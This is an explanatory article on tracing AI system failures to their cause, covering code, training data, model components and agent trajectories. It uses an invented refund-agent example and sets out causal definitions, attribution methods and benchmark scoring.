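# Tracing a failure of an AI system to the part responsible

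## Where the cause of an AI failure can lie

Failure localization means finding which part of a system is responsible when the system does something wrong. Programmers have long done this for ordinary software, where the responsible part is usually a line of code. In AI systems, the cause can also lie in the examples a model learned from, the components inside the model, or the long chains of actions that AI agents take on their own. Different research communities study these possible causes, using different methods and different criteria for a correct answer.

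In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer's parcel arrived late, and the shop's current policy entitles her to 60 euros, but the agent pays her 80. The record of its work has ten steps. At step 3, the agent searches the shop's documents and retrieves an outdated policy, which allowed 80 euros. At step 5, it rereads the policy before relying on it but does not check the date. At step 9, it makes the payment, which nobody can reverse, and at step 10 it closes the ticket. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a similar setting, a simulated retailer in which agents have to tell the current compensation policy from an outdated one and issue refunds that they cannot take back.

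### Four places to look

The search tool is ordinary code and may contain a bug. For example, one line might sort documents by how well their words match the query and ignore the date they took effect. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey, follows an engineering standard that distinguishes between a fault, an error and a failure. The fault is the bad line. The error is the wrong state that arises when the line runs, here an old document at the top of the results. The failure is the effect visible outside the system, here the 80 euros. Such a fault can remain in the code for months without doing harm, as long as no search returns two versions of the same policy.

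To find the faulty line, a programmer would normally start from a test, a short program that runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. A test of the search tool might search for the refund policy and fail unless the current version comes first. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes software fault localization as a task that takes failing tests or a written bug report and produces a list of suspicious files, methods or lines, ranked by how likely each is to contain the fault.

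But suppose the search tool returned both versions, with the old one first. Then someone has to explain why the agent trusted the first document, and that leads to the language model at its centre. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, the parameters, which training sets little by little. Training runs the model on an example and computes a loss, which measures how far the prediction was from the text that actually followed. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every parameter, the direction and strength with which a small change would raise the loss. Each parameter then moves a little the other way:

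θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a smaller, specialized set of examples after the general training has ended. The shop might have fine-tuned its model on old refund tickets. If the first document was the right one in nearly all of those tickets, fine-tuning would have pushed the model towards using the first document without reading further.

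*Traceprop* (2026) defines training-data attribution as the problem of deciding which training examples were responsible for a given prediction. A method takes the trained model, the training set and one output, and returns an influence score for each example, which estimates how the output would change if that example had more or less weight. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the underlying question as counterfactual, namely how the prediction would change if someone altered or removed the example. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this directly, but it would take far too much compute for a large model, so many methods estimate the change from gradients.

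Wherever the habit came from, something inside the finished model now carries it out. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the design as a shared channel, the residual stream, to which every layer adds. The channel holds a list of numbers for each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions: for the position at hand, a head computes a weight for each position it can read and copies information in proportion. Blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) then transform the information at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream h after layer ℓ is

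h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where Attn_ℓ is the sum of what the layer's attention heads write and h′_ℓ is the stream just after they have written it. The values that these components compute on a particular input are the model's activations. Parameters stay fixed once training is over, while activations differ from one prompt to the next. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one out or swap in another and watch what happens to the output.

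In the refund case, one attention head might carry the figure 80 from the policy text to the place where the model writes the payment, while no component makes the amount depend on the policy's date. A circuit localization method takes the model, one or more inputs and a measurable behaviour, such as the probability of writing 80 rather than 60. It returns a score for each component, or a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token. They are therefore well suited to the refund amount but poorly suited to the missing check at step 5, where the failure spreads over a whole passage of reasoning.

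Scoring training examples and scoring model components are similar methods, although they have separate literatures. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that both assign scores to candidate parts for a given output, using the same few techniques: changing a part and measuring the effect, following gradients, or fitting a simple linear model to approximate the complicated one.

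The last place to look is the run itself. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as to search the documents or issue a refund. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. The record of this process is called the trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step of a trajectory as containing the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took, and what the environment returned. Some systems divide the work among several agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual form of the search for a responsible step, in which a failure attribution method takes the task and the full log of a failed run and returns one agent and one step. If the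 shop had used one agent to find documents and another to issue refunds, the method might return "the finder, at step 3".

This kind of method has the fewest requirements. It needs no source code, training data or access to the model's internals, so it works on a model that the shop rents from another company. But it also explains less. From the answer "step 5", the shop learns where the run went wrong, but not why the model skipped the check.

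All four answers can be true of the same 80-euro failure. The tickets shaped the components, the components produced the skipped check, and the skipped check mattered only because the search tool put the old policy first. *HPFA* (2026), a method for attributing failures of reasoning and of agents, lists reasoning, memory, tool execution and communication between agents as sources of failure, and notes that errors travel from one to the next, so a failure can become visible far from its source. Each family of methods searches only its own kind of part, so choosing a method means guessing the kind of cause in advance. For example, a data attribution method will rank one of the shop's old tickets first even if the only fault is a bad line in the search tool.

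### Noticing, locating, repairing

Someone has to detect a failure before anyone can trace its cause. Traditional programs often stop with an error message at the point where something breaks. Agents can fail silently, as Huo and colleagues stress, and the refund agent closes its ticket as usual. A bookkeeper may discover the mistake weeks later when comparing payments with the policy. Detection also needs a standard of correctness, which is easy to state exactly for an amount of money but much harder to state for the tone of the e-mail to the customer, because many different e-mails would be acceptable.

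Localization comes next, and names a part or ranks several without changing the system. Repair changes a part, and succeeds if the failure goes away. Success is harder to judge with agents, because the same request can lead to different runs. If the refund agent started again from the beginning, it might happen to find the current policy and pay 60 euros even though nobody had fixed anything.

Repairs also differ in scope. Huo and colleagues separate methods that correct the current run from methods that carry a lesson over to later tasks. Writing 60 in place of 80 just before step 9 corrects one customer's refund but leaves the search tool unchanged, so the next late parcel may cost the shop another 20 euros.

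Which part, then, should a localization name? Three candidates are easy to confuse:

- The origin is the earliest part at which something went wrong.
- The decisive step is the earliest step in a failed run whose correction would have made the run succeed.
- A repair point is any part whose change removes the failure, whether or not the failure began there.

If a better search would have found the current policy, step 3 is the decisive step. The problem also enters the run there, so anyone who looks only at the trajectory will call step 3 the origin. But if the shop never loaded the new policy into its document store, no search could have found it. The origin then lies outside the run, and the decisive step is step 5, where the agent could have noticed the old date and asked a member of staff.

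The literature does not always distinguish these. Zhang, Yin and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions to match, turns the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps that rule and warns that the visible symptom may appear well after the decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) treats the earliest decisive step as the origin of the failure, which is true in the first version of the refund story but not in the second.

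Other definitions pick out different steps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, a collection of long failed runs, look for the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error which is still unrepaired at the end. Under their rules, a later check that misses the error does not replace the step that introduced it, so the answer is step 3, not step 5. They also report that another benchmark, TraceElephant, marks the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In the refund run that would be step 9, because the agent can still correct the error until the money leaves the account.

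In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) mark three moments in a failed run: the decisive error, the point after which they saw no recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. They call the distance between the first two the fix window. For the refund, it runs from step 3 to step 9, and a correction during those six steps would still have helped. The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, settled the outcome, and it need not be the first error in the run.

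An engineer with a broken system may care most about the repair point. Canale and Soulis describe a case much like the refund, in which an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. The run can be repaired at step 5, by making the agent read the policy, or at step 40, by issuing the right amount. Under a root-cause label, only one of these would count as correct, but the operator wants to know whether the repair works. *DCFA* (2026), a method for attributing failures in teams of agents, instead calls the decisive error the most actionable point for repair. That seems too strong as a general rule. The engineer may be unable to change the earliest point, for instance if it lies in training data that belongs to the model's vendor. A later repair may be easier to make and prevent more failures. For example, a rule in the payment tool that rejects any amount above what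 the current policy allows would stop this overpayment and also one caused by bad arithmetic.

The origin still matters, because the rule in the payment tool would not stop the agent from quoting the old policy in an e-mail. Anyone who wants to know why agents fail, rather than how to rescue a run, also needs labels for causes, as Canale and Soulis themselves say.

### Scoring an answer

Methods that return a ranked list usually get a top-k score: the share, or simply the number, of cases in which a truly faulty part appears among the first k entries. Fault localization researchers also use the EXAM score, which measures how much of the list a programmer must read before reaching the fault. In the version that *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) uses,

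EXAM = r / (N − 1)

where N is the number of candidate lines and r the number of innocent lines that come before the faulty one. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The two scores can give very different impressions. In a program of 10,001 lines, an EXAM score of 0.05 sounds excellent, and it means reading 500 innocent lines first. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) prefers the top-k kind of score for this reason: a developer will look at the first five or ten entries and then give up, so differences further down the list hardly matter.

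Most failure attribution methods for agents name a single answer, so the natural score is exact match. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the method names the right step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls agent accuracy strictly coarser, because one agent may act many times in a run. The refund agent works alone, so any method that names an agent would have perfect agent accuracy. Some researchers also accept near misses. *LongRCA Bench* reports a score that allows an error of up to five steps. That is a small margin in a run of 150 steps, but in the ten-step refund run, where step 3 is the right answer, it would accept any step from 1 to 8.

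*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains that one common kind of benchmark for training data attribution tests whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. Circuits often have no known correct answers to check against. Researchers commonly count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen set of inputs.

Each of these scores compares the method's answer with a ground truth. For software, the ground truth often comes from the patch a programmer wrote to fix the bug, and every place the patch did not change counts as wrong. But a bug can have several good fixes, and Shi and colleagues argue that evaluation should allow for alternative repair locations. For agent runs, the ground truth is usually the judgement of people who read the log. Researchers can also plant an error in a known place, or correct the step the method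 named and let the agent continue to see whether it succeeds.

The choice of test can decide whether an answer counts as correct. For example, a method that names step 5 as the cause of the failure in the refund run scores zero if its answer is compared with a label for the step that introduced the error. The same answer is correct if the test is to make the agent check the date at step 5 and let it continue, and the agent then finds the current policy and pays 60 euros.

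## What it means for one part to be the cause

Most ways of checking a localization rest on the idea that a cause makes a difference. If the search tool had put the current policy first, the shop would have paid 60 euros, so the bad search result is a cause of the overpayment. Lawyers call this the but-for test: but for A, B would not have happened. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states it with structural equations, which compute the value of each variable in a system from the values of others. An event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both happened and there is some other value x′ for which

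[X ← x′] ¬φ

If someone forces X to be x′ and uses the other equations to work out what follows, the outcome does not occur.

The test concerns one particular event. Halpern distinguishes this "actual" causation, as in "the faulty brakes caused yesterday's accident", from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". An engineer may know that outdated documents tend to cause overpayments without knowing what caused this overpayment.

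Too many things pass the test. The shop would not have overpaid if the customer had never asked for compensation, but nobody would call her request a fault. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, therefore refines the definition to account for what is normal. A search tool that works as designed is more normal than one that does not, while a customer who gives up money she is owed is arguably less normal than one who asks for it. The refinement helps, though people can also disagree about what is normal.

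### What takes the part's place

The formula only requires some other value x′, so whoever runs the test has to choose one. Suppose an engineer deletes the search result from the refund run, leaving the agent with no policy. The agent may ask a member of staff and pay 60 euros, or it may fall back on the 80 euros in its fine-tuning tickets, in which case the search doesn't appear to be the cause. If the engineer instead replaces the old policy with the current one, the agent pays 60 euros and the search does appear to be the cause. Deleting the search result tests whether the agent needed it in order to fail, while replacing it tests whether a correct result would have prevented the failure.

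The choice is harder inside a model, because usually nobody knows what a correct activation would be. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the common substitutes: zero, the component's average over a set of inputs, its value on a different input (resampling), a constant chosen to keep the model's loss low, and its value when noise is added to the input. Setting a component to zero may not simply remove it, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Averages and resampled values remove less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If all of those inputs are refund requests in English, the substitute still carries that information, and the experiment isolates whatever differs, such as the amount.

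The choice of replacement value can change the result a great deal. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that kept a circuit and replaced everything outside it. The model kept its prediction in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it was a resampled value. This is because some components outside the circuit lower the predicted token's score. Setting them to zero removes that effect, so the token can score higher than in the intact model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs they came from when the other components received resampled values. With zeros, the advantage vanished, and in two models it reversed. By contrast, the ranking of components in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) stayed stable under four kinds of replacement, though this was tested on one task in the small language model GPT-2.

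A step in an agent run can be replaced with either a correct action, which somebody has to write, or a new action sampled from the same agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) samples new actions and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. If the refund agent skips the date check every time, resampling step 5 changes nothing, so this method assigns the step no blame, even though a correct action there would have prevented the failure.

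An engineer also has to decide whether to change what the agent sees or what is true in the world. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) insist on this distinction in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. The choice hardly matters before step 9, because the only damage is the old policy in the agent's history. After step 9, the engineer can edit the history to show a payment of 60 euros, but the bank has still sent 80. The agent would then be acting in a situation that could never have come about by itself, so its behaviour there is weak evidence about the original failure.

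### When either of two causes would have been enough

Even with the substitute settled, the but-for test can fail. Take a system whose output is the larger of two numbers:

output = max(A, B), with A = B = 1

When A and B are both 1 and either is enough to produce the output, setting only one of them to 0 changes nothing. Setting both to 0 removes the output. By the but-for test, neither A nor B is a cause, although nothing else produced the output. The same would be true of the refund agent if the shop had told it to pay the highest amount any document allows, and both the search result and an old note gave 80 euros. Correcting only one of them would leave the payment at 80 euros.

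Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, measured how redundant causes affect diagnosis. In a simulated payment system, scripted agents (with no language model) lost money because messages between financial systems went missing or arrived late. In 70 episodes, Sharma planted two faults that were each enough to cause the loss. Repairing one message at a time never identified the cause, while searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss identified it in all 70 episodes. When the simulator generated faults in its ordinary way, no single repair helped at all in 5.6% of the episodes where such faults caused losses. The rate may be quite different in a real payment system. Redundancy also occurs in real language models, where *Conditional Co-Ablation* found backup components by removing components jointly.

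In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define actual causation in a way that can handle such cases. Their definition applies the but-for test under a contingency, an imagined change to something else. In Halpern's example, lightning and an arsonist's match were each sufficient to start a forest fire, so fire = max(lightning, match). If the arsonist had not dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. The same reasoning makes the match a cause. The definition also requires that the fire still happen under the contingency as long as the lightning strikes, even if other variables on the way to the fire are reset to their actual values. This condition rules out cases where the imagined change alone would prevent the fire.

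The 2015 version is simpler and stricter. X = x, which may combine several events, is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- X = x and φ both happened.
- There are other variables W, frozen at the values w they really had, and an alternative x′, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When testing the lightning alone, this version does not allow us to suppose that the match was never dropped, because the arsonist did drop it. Only the lightning and the match together pass the test, so each is part of a cause. If the fire had needed both, so that fire = min(lightning, match), each would be a cause by itself. This distinction is useful for debugging because one repair ends a failure that needs both faults, but two are required when either fault is enough.

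Freezing also handles cases where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Her throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fact frozen, the bottle would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is the cause. Billy's throw is not, because no fact can be frozen that makes the shattering depend on it.

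Knowing the actual cause of a failure may not be enough to know what to change. Suppose the refund agent reads 80 euros in the search result, and would have used an old note with the same figure only if the search had returned nothing. The search result, not the note, caused the overpayment. But switching the search off would not prevent the overpayment, because the agent would then use the note.

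These definitions treat causation as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add degrees:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the part in question. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes has degree 1. The search result and the note, in the shop that pays the highest amount, have degree 1/2 each.

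The degrees do not have to add up to 1; in the 6–5 election they add up to 6. They measure how close a part came to making the difference by itself, so they cannot be used to divide a 20-euro loss among the parts that produced it. Shapley values, a method from game theory, are designed for that. The degrees also depend on which imagined changes are reasonable, and people disagree about that. Suzy's throw has degree 1 if it is acceptable to suppose that Billy, who never misses, would have missed, and 1/2 if it is not.

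### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced failure attribution for agents, apply the but-for test to each mistake in a run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ^(t) be the run that results when a correct action replaces the mistake at step t. The earlier steps stay as they were and the later ones change to fit. The decisive step is then

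t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0 }

In the refund run, a correction at step 3, 5 or 9 would have worked, so the formula picks step 3.

Which error counts as decisive depends on how the later steps change after a correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust them "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make almost any early error decisive. Suppose the agent had misspelled the customer's name in an internal note at step 2. If someone corrects the name and also makes every later action correct, the run succeeds, and step 2 counts as the decisive error. Letting the agent continue by itself after the correction seems more sensible, but then the answer may vary from one continuation to the next.

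Choosing the earliest step as the cause is also a convention. *DoVer* (2025) describes sessions in which agents make several separate attempts at a task, each with its own error. If correcting the error in either of two attempts would have made the session succeed, the first error is no more a cause than the second.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, look for the moment when the last chance disappears. Let T≤t be the run up to and including step t, let T′ be a way of continuing it, and let Ω be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Their responsible step is

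t* = min { t : Ω(T≤t ⊕ T′) = 0 for every feasible T′ }

where ⊕ joins the two pieces. In the refund run this gives step 9, since until the payment the agent can still search again, ask a member of staff or enter 60 instead of 80. Chen and colleagues call this the decisive step too, although it is not the earliest step whose correction would have helped.

They add an informal rule that can give a third answer. If a later step is explicitly meant to catch an earlier error and misses it, the failure belongs to that later step. If the shop had made step 5 an official check of the policy's date, the failure would belong to step 5 under this rule. The formula would still give step 9, because an agent that has missed a check may still recover.

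"Every feasible continuation" is also a demanding condition for a language model that chooses its words partly at random. There may always be some tiny chance that it does the right thing. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, work with probabilities instead. They write V(h_t) for the chance that the same agent succeeds if it resumes after step t with the steps it has left. The loss at step t is

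Δ_t = V(h_(t−1)) − V(h_t)

and dividing it by the chance of success at the start gives the step's share of responsibility. On a failed run the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the refund agent's chance of success is 0.8 at the start, 0.3 after step 3, 0.1 after step 5 and 0 after step 9. The losses at these steps are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so their shares of the total loss are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss the "decisive step". The decisive step here is step 3, and a decisive step need not be the earliest correctable one. Their point of no return is the first step from which the chance stays, with statistical confidence, at or below a small threshold (15% in their experiments). With enough reruns to establish these numbers, that would be step 5, even though the chance doesn't reach 0 until step 9.

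These figures are specific to one agent. An agent that always checked dates before paying would lose almost nothing at step 3, so the same bad search result would carry almost no responsibility.

### When the agent simply stops

Now suppose the agent finds the right policy, writes the customer a friendly message and closes the ticket without paying. The run has failed. But no money has moved, and a member of staff could pay the 60 euros the next morning, so none of the agent's steps made success impossible.

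Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this an omission, as opposed to a harmful action, which makes the goal unreachable. Their agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and a run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. They identify a harmful action by finding the agent's earliest change after which a known list of correct actions no longer leads to that state. An omission contains no such change, so by convention they label the point where the agent gave up, either the hand-off to a human or the last use of a tool. In one set of 596 failed runs, only 66 had a step that this procedure could verify.

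Applied mechanically, both formal definitions still give an answer for the closed ticket, but not a very informative one. Nothing is left to continue once the run is over, so Chen and colleagues' formula selects the closing step because it is the last. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it is hard to say where the mistake was. The agent could have paid at step 6, 7, 8 or 9, and not paying at step 6 was no mistake while it could still pay at step 7. Only closing the ticket was clearly wrong, so this definition also selects the end of the run. The reason the agent never paid may lie elsewhere, for instance in an instruction to close tickets quickly.

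### What a definition leaves open

Once somebody has chosen the variables, the substitute and the outcome, the rest is a matter of fact. Two engineers who rerun the same correction on the same agent should get the same answer, apart from sampling error. But Halpern and Pearl point out that C can cause E in one model of a situation and not in a closely related one, and they regard this as a feature of their account. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) argues that calling an event the actual cause can be partly subjective without causation itself being completely subjective.

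The part identified as the cause can depend on which variables the model includes. In Sharma's payment system, a method that could change only the agent's actions attributed every loss from faulty messages to the agent, because its model contained no other possible cause. Repairing the part it identified recovered none of the lost money.

People who read logs also disagree about what counts as a correct run. One analyst may expect the agents to search the web first, while another is content for them to start by writing code. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the steps that led to failure in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. The paper concludes that one failure can have several valid attributions. That seems right, though the 60% figure partly reflects the study's design, which deliberately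 gave the experts no guiding perspective. A stated definition would probably remove some of the disagreement, but which definition to use depends on what the diagnosis is for.

Someone repairing a failure needs a set of changes that ends it, preferably a small set. Sharma's search for such a set took 2.3 reruns per episode on average, compared with 280.1 for using Shapley values to divide the whole loss among the messages. A program that supervises a live run may not have to identify a cause. Shen and colleagues propose restarting the agent when a new attempt in the remaining steps is sufficiently more likely to succeed than continuing. For the refund agent, this makes sense only before step 9, because a restart does not recover the money.

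The number of future overpayments that a date check at step 5 would prevent depends on how often old documents cause overpayments. Any claim about that frequency is a general causal claim of the kind Halpern sets aside, and no experiment on one run can establish it.

Accountability depends partly on what the agent could have known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before it acted. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, the one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its fatal side effect has no blame given what he knew, but may have a great deal given what he should have known.

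In the refund case, the missed check at step 5 is much more serious if the old policy had a date on it. If it had none, more of the blame falls on whoever left the document in the store. Chockler and Halpern's measure leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, which a moral judgement would also need to consider.

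## Comparing failing and passing tests of a program

Code is the easiest of the four places to search. A programmer can run a program hundreds of times, each run normally gives the same result, and a tool can record exactly which lines took part. Suppose the shop's engineers have ten tests for the search tool, and two of them fail because the tool returns the outdated refund policy first. Spectrum-based fault localization looks for lines that failing tests run and passing tests mostly do not. The "spectrum" is the record of which parts of the program each test runs. The method has four steps:

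1. Run every test and record the lines it runs.
2. For each line, count how many failing tests and how many passing tests ran it.
3. Turn the counts into a suspiciousness score, which is higher the more closely running the line goes together with failing.
4. Sort the lines by score, so that a programmer can start reading at the top.

Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas for the third step. One of the most successful is Ochiai:

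score = e_f / √(F · (e_f + e_p))

Here e_f is the number of failing tests that run the line, e_p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the number of all failing tests. A line gets a score of 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does. With 2 failing and 8 passing tests, three lines of the search tool might score as follows:

| Tests that run the line | Calculation | Score |
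|---|---|---|
| Both failing tests and one passing test | 2 / √(2 · 3) | 0.82 |
| One failing test only | 1 / √(2 · 1) | 0.71 |
| All ten tests | 2 / √(2 · 10) | 0.45 |

### Why a harmless line can rank first

The low score for a line that every test runs is usually sensible, since most such lines are correct. But suppose the fault is in a condition that decides whether two documents are versions of the same policy. Every search evaluates this condition, so it scores 0.45. When the condition gives the wrong answer, the tool runs a line that formats a list of unrelated documents. That line is correct, but only the two failing tests run it, so it scores 2 / √(2 · 2) = 1 and ranks first.

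Callaghan and Fischer (2023), in *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction*, describe a similar case in a short program with three faults and 26 tests. Line 12 has no fault, but the only tests that run it are three that a faulty branch at line 9 sends there, and all three fail. So Ochiai and two other common formulas, Tarantula and DStar, rank line 12 first. A programmer following Ochiai's ranking would read an average of 6.5 fault-free lines before reaching the last of the three faults, compared with 1.5 for Tarantula.

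The FLITSR method takes the top-ranked line, sets aside the failing tests that ran it, and ranks the lines again using the remaining tests. In the example, the second and third rounds put the faults at lines 23 and 6 at the top. This helps when a program has several faults, because the failures from one fault no longer hide the others. FLITSR does not stop line 12 from ranking first, and no formula can separate lines that always run together, since their counts are identical.

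These scores are correlations. Nobody has changed the suspicious line to see whether the failing test would then pass, so a high score does not show that the line meets the but-for test.

### Changing the program and running it again

Mutation-based localization does change the program. It makes many small alterations, called mutants, such as replacing a "less than" with a "greater than", and reruns the tests on each one. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* describes two ways of scoring the results. The first, MUSE, gives each mutant the score

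fixed − (f2p / p2f) · broken

where "fixed" is the number of failing tests that now pass and "broken" is the number of passing tests that now fail. The weight in front of "broken" compares how many tests go from fail to pass on any mutant (f2p) with how many go from pass to fail (p2f). A line's score is the average over its mutants.

In the search tool, suppose that both failing tests pass on some mutant and all eight passing tests fail on some mutant. The weight is then 2/8 = 0.25. A mutant of the faulty condition that repairs both failing tests and breaks one passing test scores 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. A mutant of the harmless formatting line repairs neither failing test, so it scores 0 or less. In this case, the intervention corrects Ochiai's mistake.

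MUSE comes close to the but-for test, with a mechanical edit as the substitute. But a mechanical edit is rarely the right fix, so Metallaxis, the other method, counts a failing test whenever the edit changes its output, even if the test still fails. This provides more evidence, but it shows only that the line affects the failing output, and changing the line might still not prevent the failure.

Delta debugging starts from the difference between a case that works and one that fails. Suppose the search tool worked on Monday and failed on Tuesday, after eight edits. The algorithm applies four of the edits to Monday's version and runs the test. If the test fails, the algorithm splits those four again. If it passes, the algorithm tries the other four. When a single edit is enough to cause the failure, three rounds of halving find it. If neither half causes the failure alone, the failure needs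 edits from both, and the algorithm tries leaving out smaller groups of edits. It stops when leaving out any one of the remaining edits would make the test pass.

The same procedure can cut a long input down to the few words that trigger a crash. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* also describes a version by Andreas Zeller that compares the values of variables in a passing run and a failing run, and reduces the differences to a minimal set that causes the failure. Halpern's definition of a cause also requires that it have no superfluous parts. A minimal set may still not contain the fault. For example, Tuesday's edit might only have let the tool read a second folder of policies, exposing a sorting fault that had been in the code for months.

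### Accuracy on real faults

Defects4J is a collection of real faults from open-source Java projects. Each fault comes with the faulty program, the programmers' fix, and at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* compared 11 techniques from seven families on 357 of these faults, in programs of 138,000 lines on average. A line counted as faulty if the fix changed or deleted it. If the fix only added code, the line right after the addition counted as faulty. A technique was credited with locating a fault if it found at least one of the faulty lines.

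| Method | Faulty line ranked first | Faulty line in the first ten | Average time per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 4% | 44% | 200 seconds |
| Metallaxis | 6% | 36% | 4,800 seconds |
| MUSE | 7% | 19% | 4,800 seconds |
| Stack trace | 6% | 11% | 1.3 seconds |
| All seven families combined | 20% | 57% | 5,700 seconds |

A stack trace lists the functions that were active when a program crashed. It is useless for most faults, but among the 90 faults that caused a crash, it ranked a faulty line first for 22%, twice as often as any other technique.

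None of the techniques was reliable alone. Ochiai did poorly at ranking the right line first, partly because of ties. It did much better with functions, ranking the right one first for 26% of faults and in the top ten for 68%. The combined method used a model trained on other faults to weight each technique's scores. Without the two mutation methods, its first-place hits fell from 72 to 52, a larger drop than from removing any other family. Changing the program therefore seems to provide information that is missing from the record of which lines ran, though it takes more than an hour per fault.

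Even these modest figures are in some doubt because of when programmers wrote the tests. Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Back to the Future!*, traced the history of 1,655 fault-exposing tests in a later version of Defects4J. After the faults were reported, programmers added 55% of these tests and modified another 22%. In one case, a program treated a value beginning with a hyphen as a new option. No test failed when the report came in, and programmers added the benchmark's test along with the fix.

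Rafi and colleagues then repeated the localization on the programs and tests as they stood just before each report. For 118 faults whose tests programmers later modified, Ochiai ranked a faulty line first in 3 cases, down from 49. The average position of the first faulty line went from 714 to 2,965.

The results also fell for 105 faults whose tests nobody had modified, with the number ranked first dropping from 10 to 2, so knowledge leaking from the fix into the tests can't be the whole explanation. The older versions may have differed in other ways, for instance by containing more faults and more failing tests. The comparison is also rather harsh on the methods. A programmer who receives a bug report often begins by writing a test that reproduces the problem, and using that test to look for the fault is fair unless the test draws on knowledge of the fix. The methods' usefulness in practice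 probably lies between the two sets of results.

### Language models that read the code

The Java comparison dates from 2018 and is now mainly of historical interest. Much recent work gives a language model a written bug report and lets it search the code, often without running any tests. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench, which pairs problem reports from open-source Python projects with the changes that resolved them. *A^2Agent* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked. It takes the correct files and functions for each task from the accepted change.

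In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) gave a language model tools to open a file, search the code for a phrase, list the folders, and show which files depend on which. The model may take up to 20 turns before it names the places to change. In 84.33% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, the first file the model named was one that the real fix had changed. On SWE-bench Verified, the first file accounted for 81.27% of the correct files on average.

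Finding the right lines was much harder. On Lite, the line ranges that the model named covered only about 39% of those that the fix edited. The 84% figure is for files, which can be thousands of lines long. It is not comparable with Ochiai's 4%, which was for single lines, in another programming language, with tests instead of a written report.

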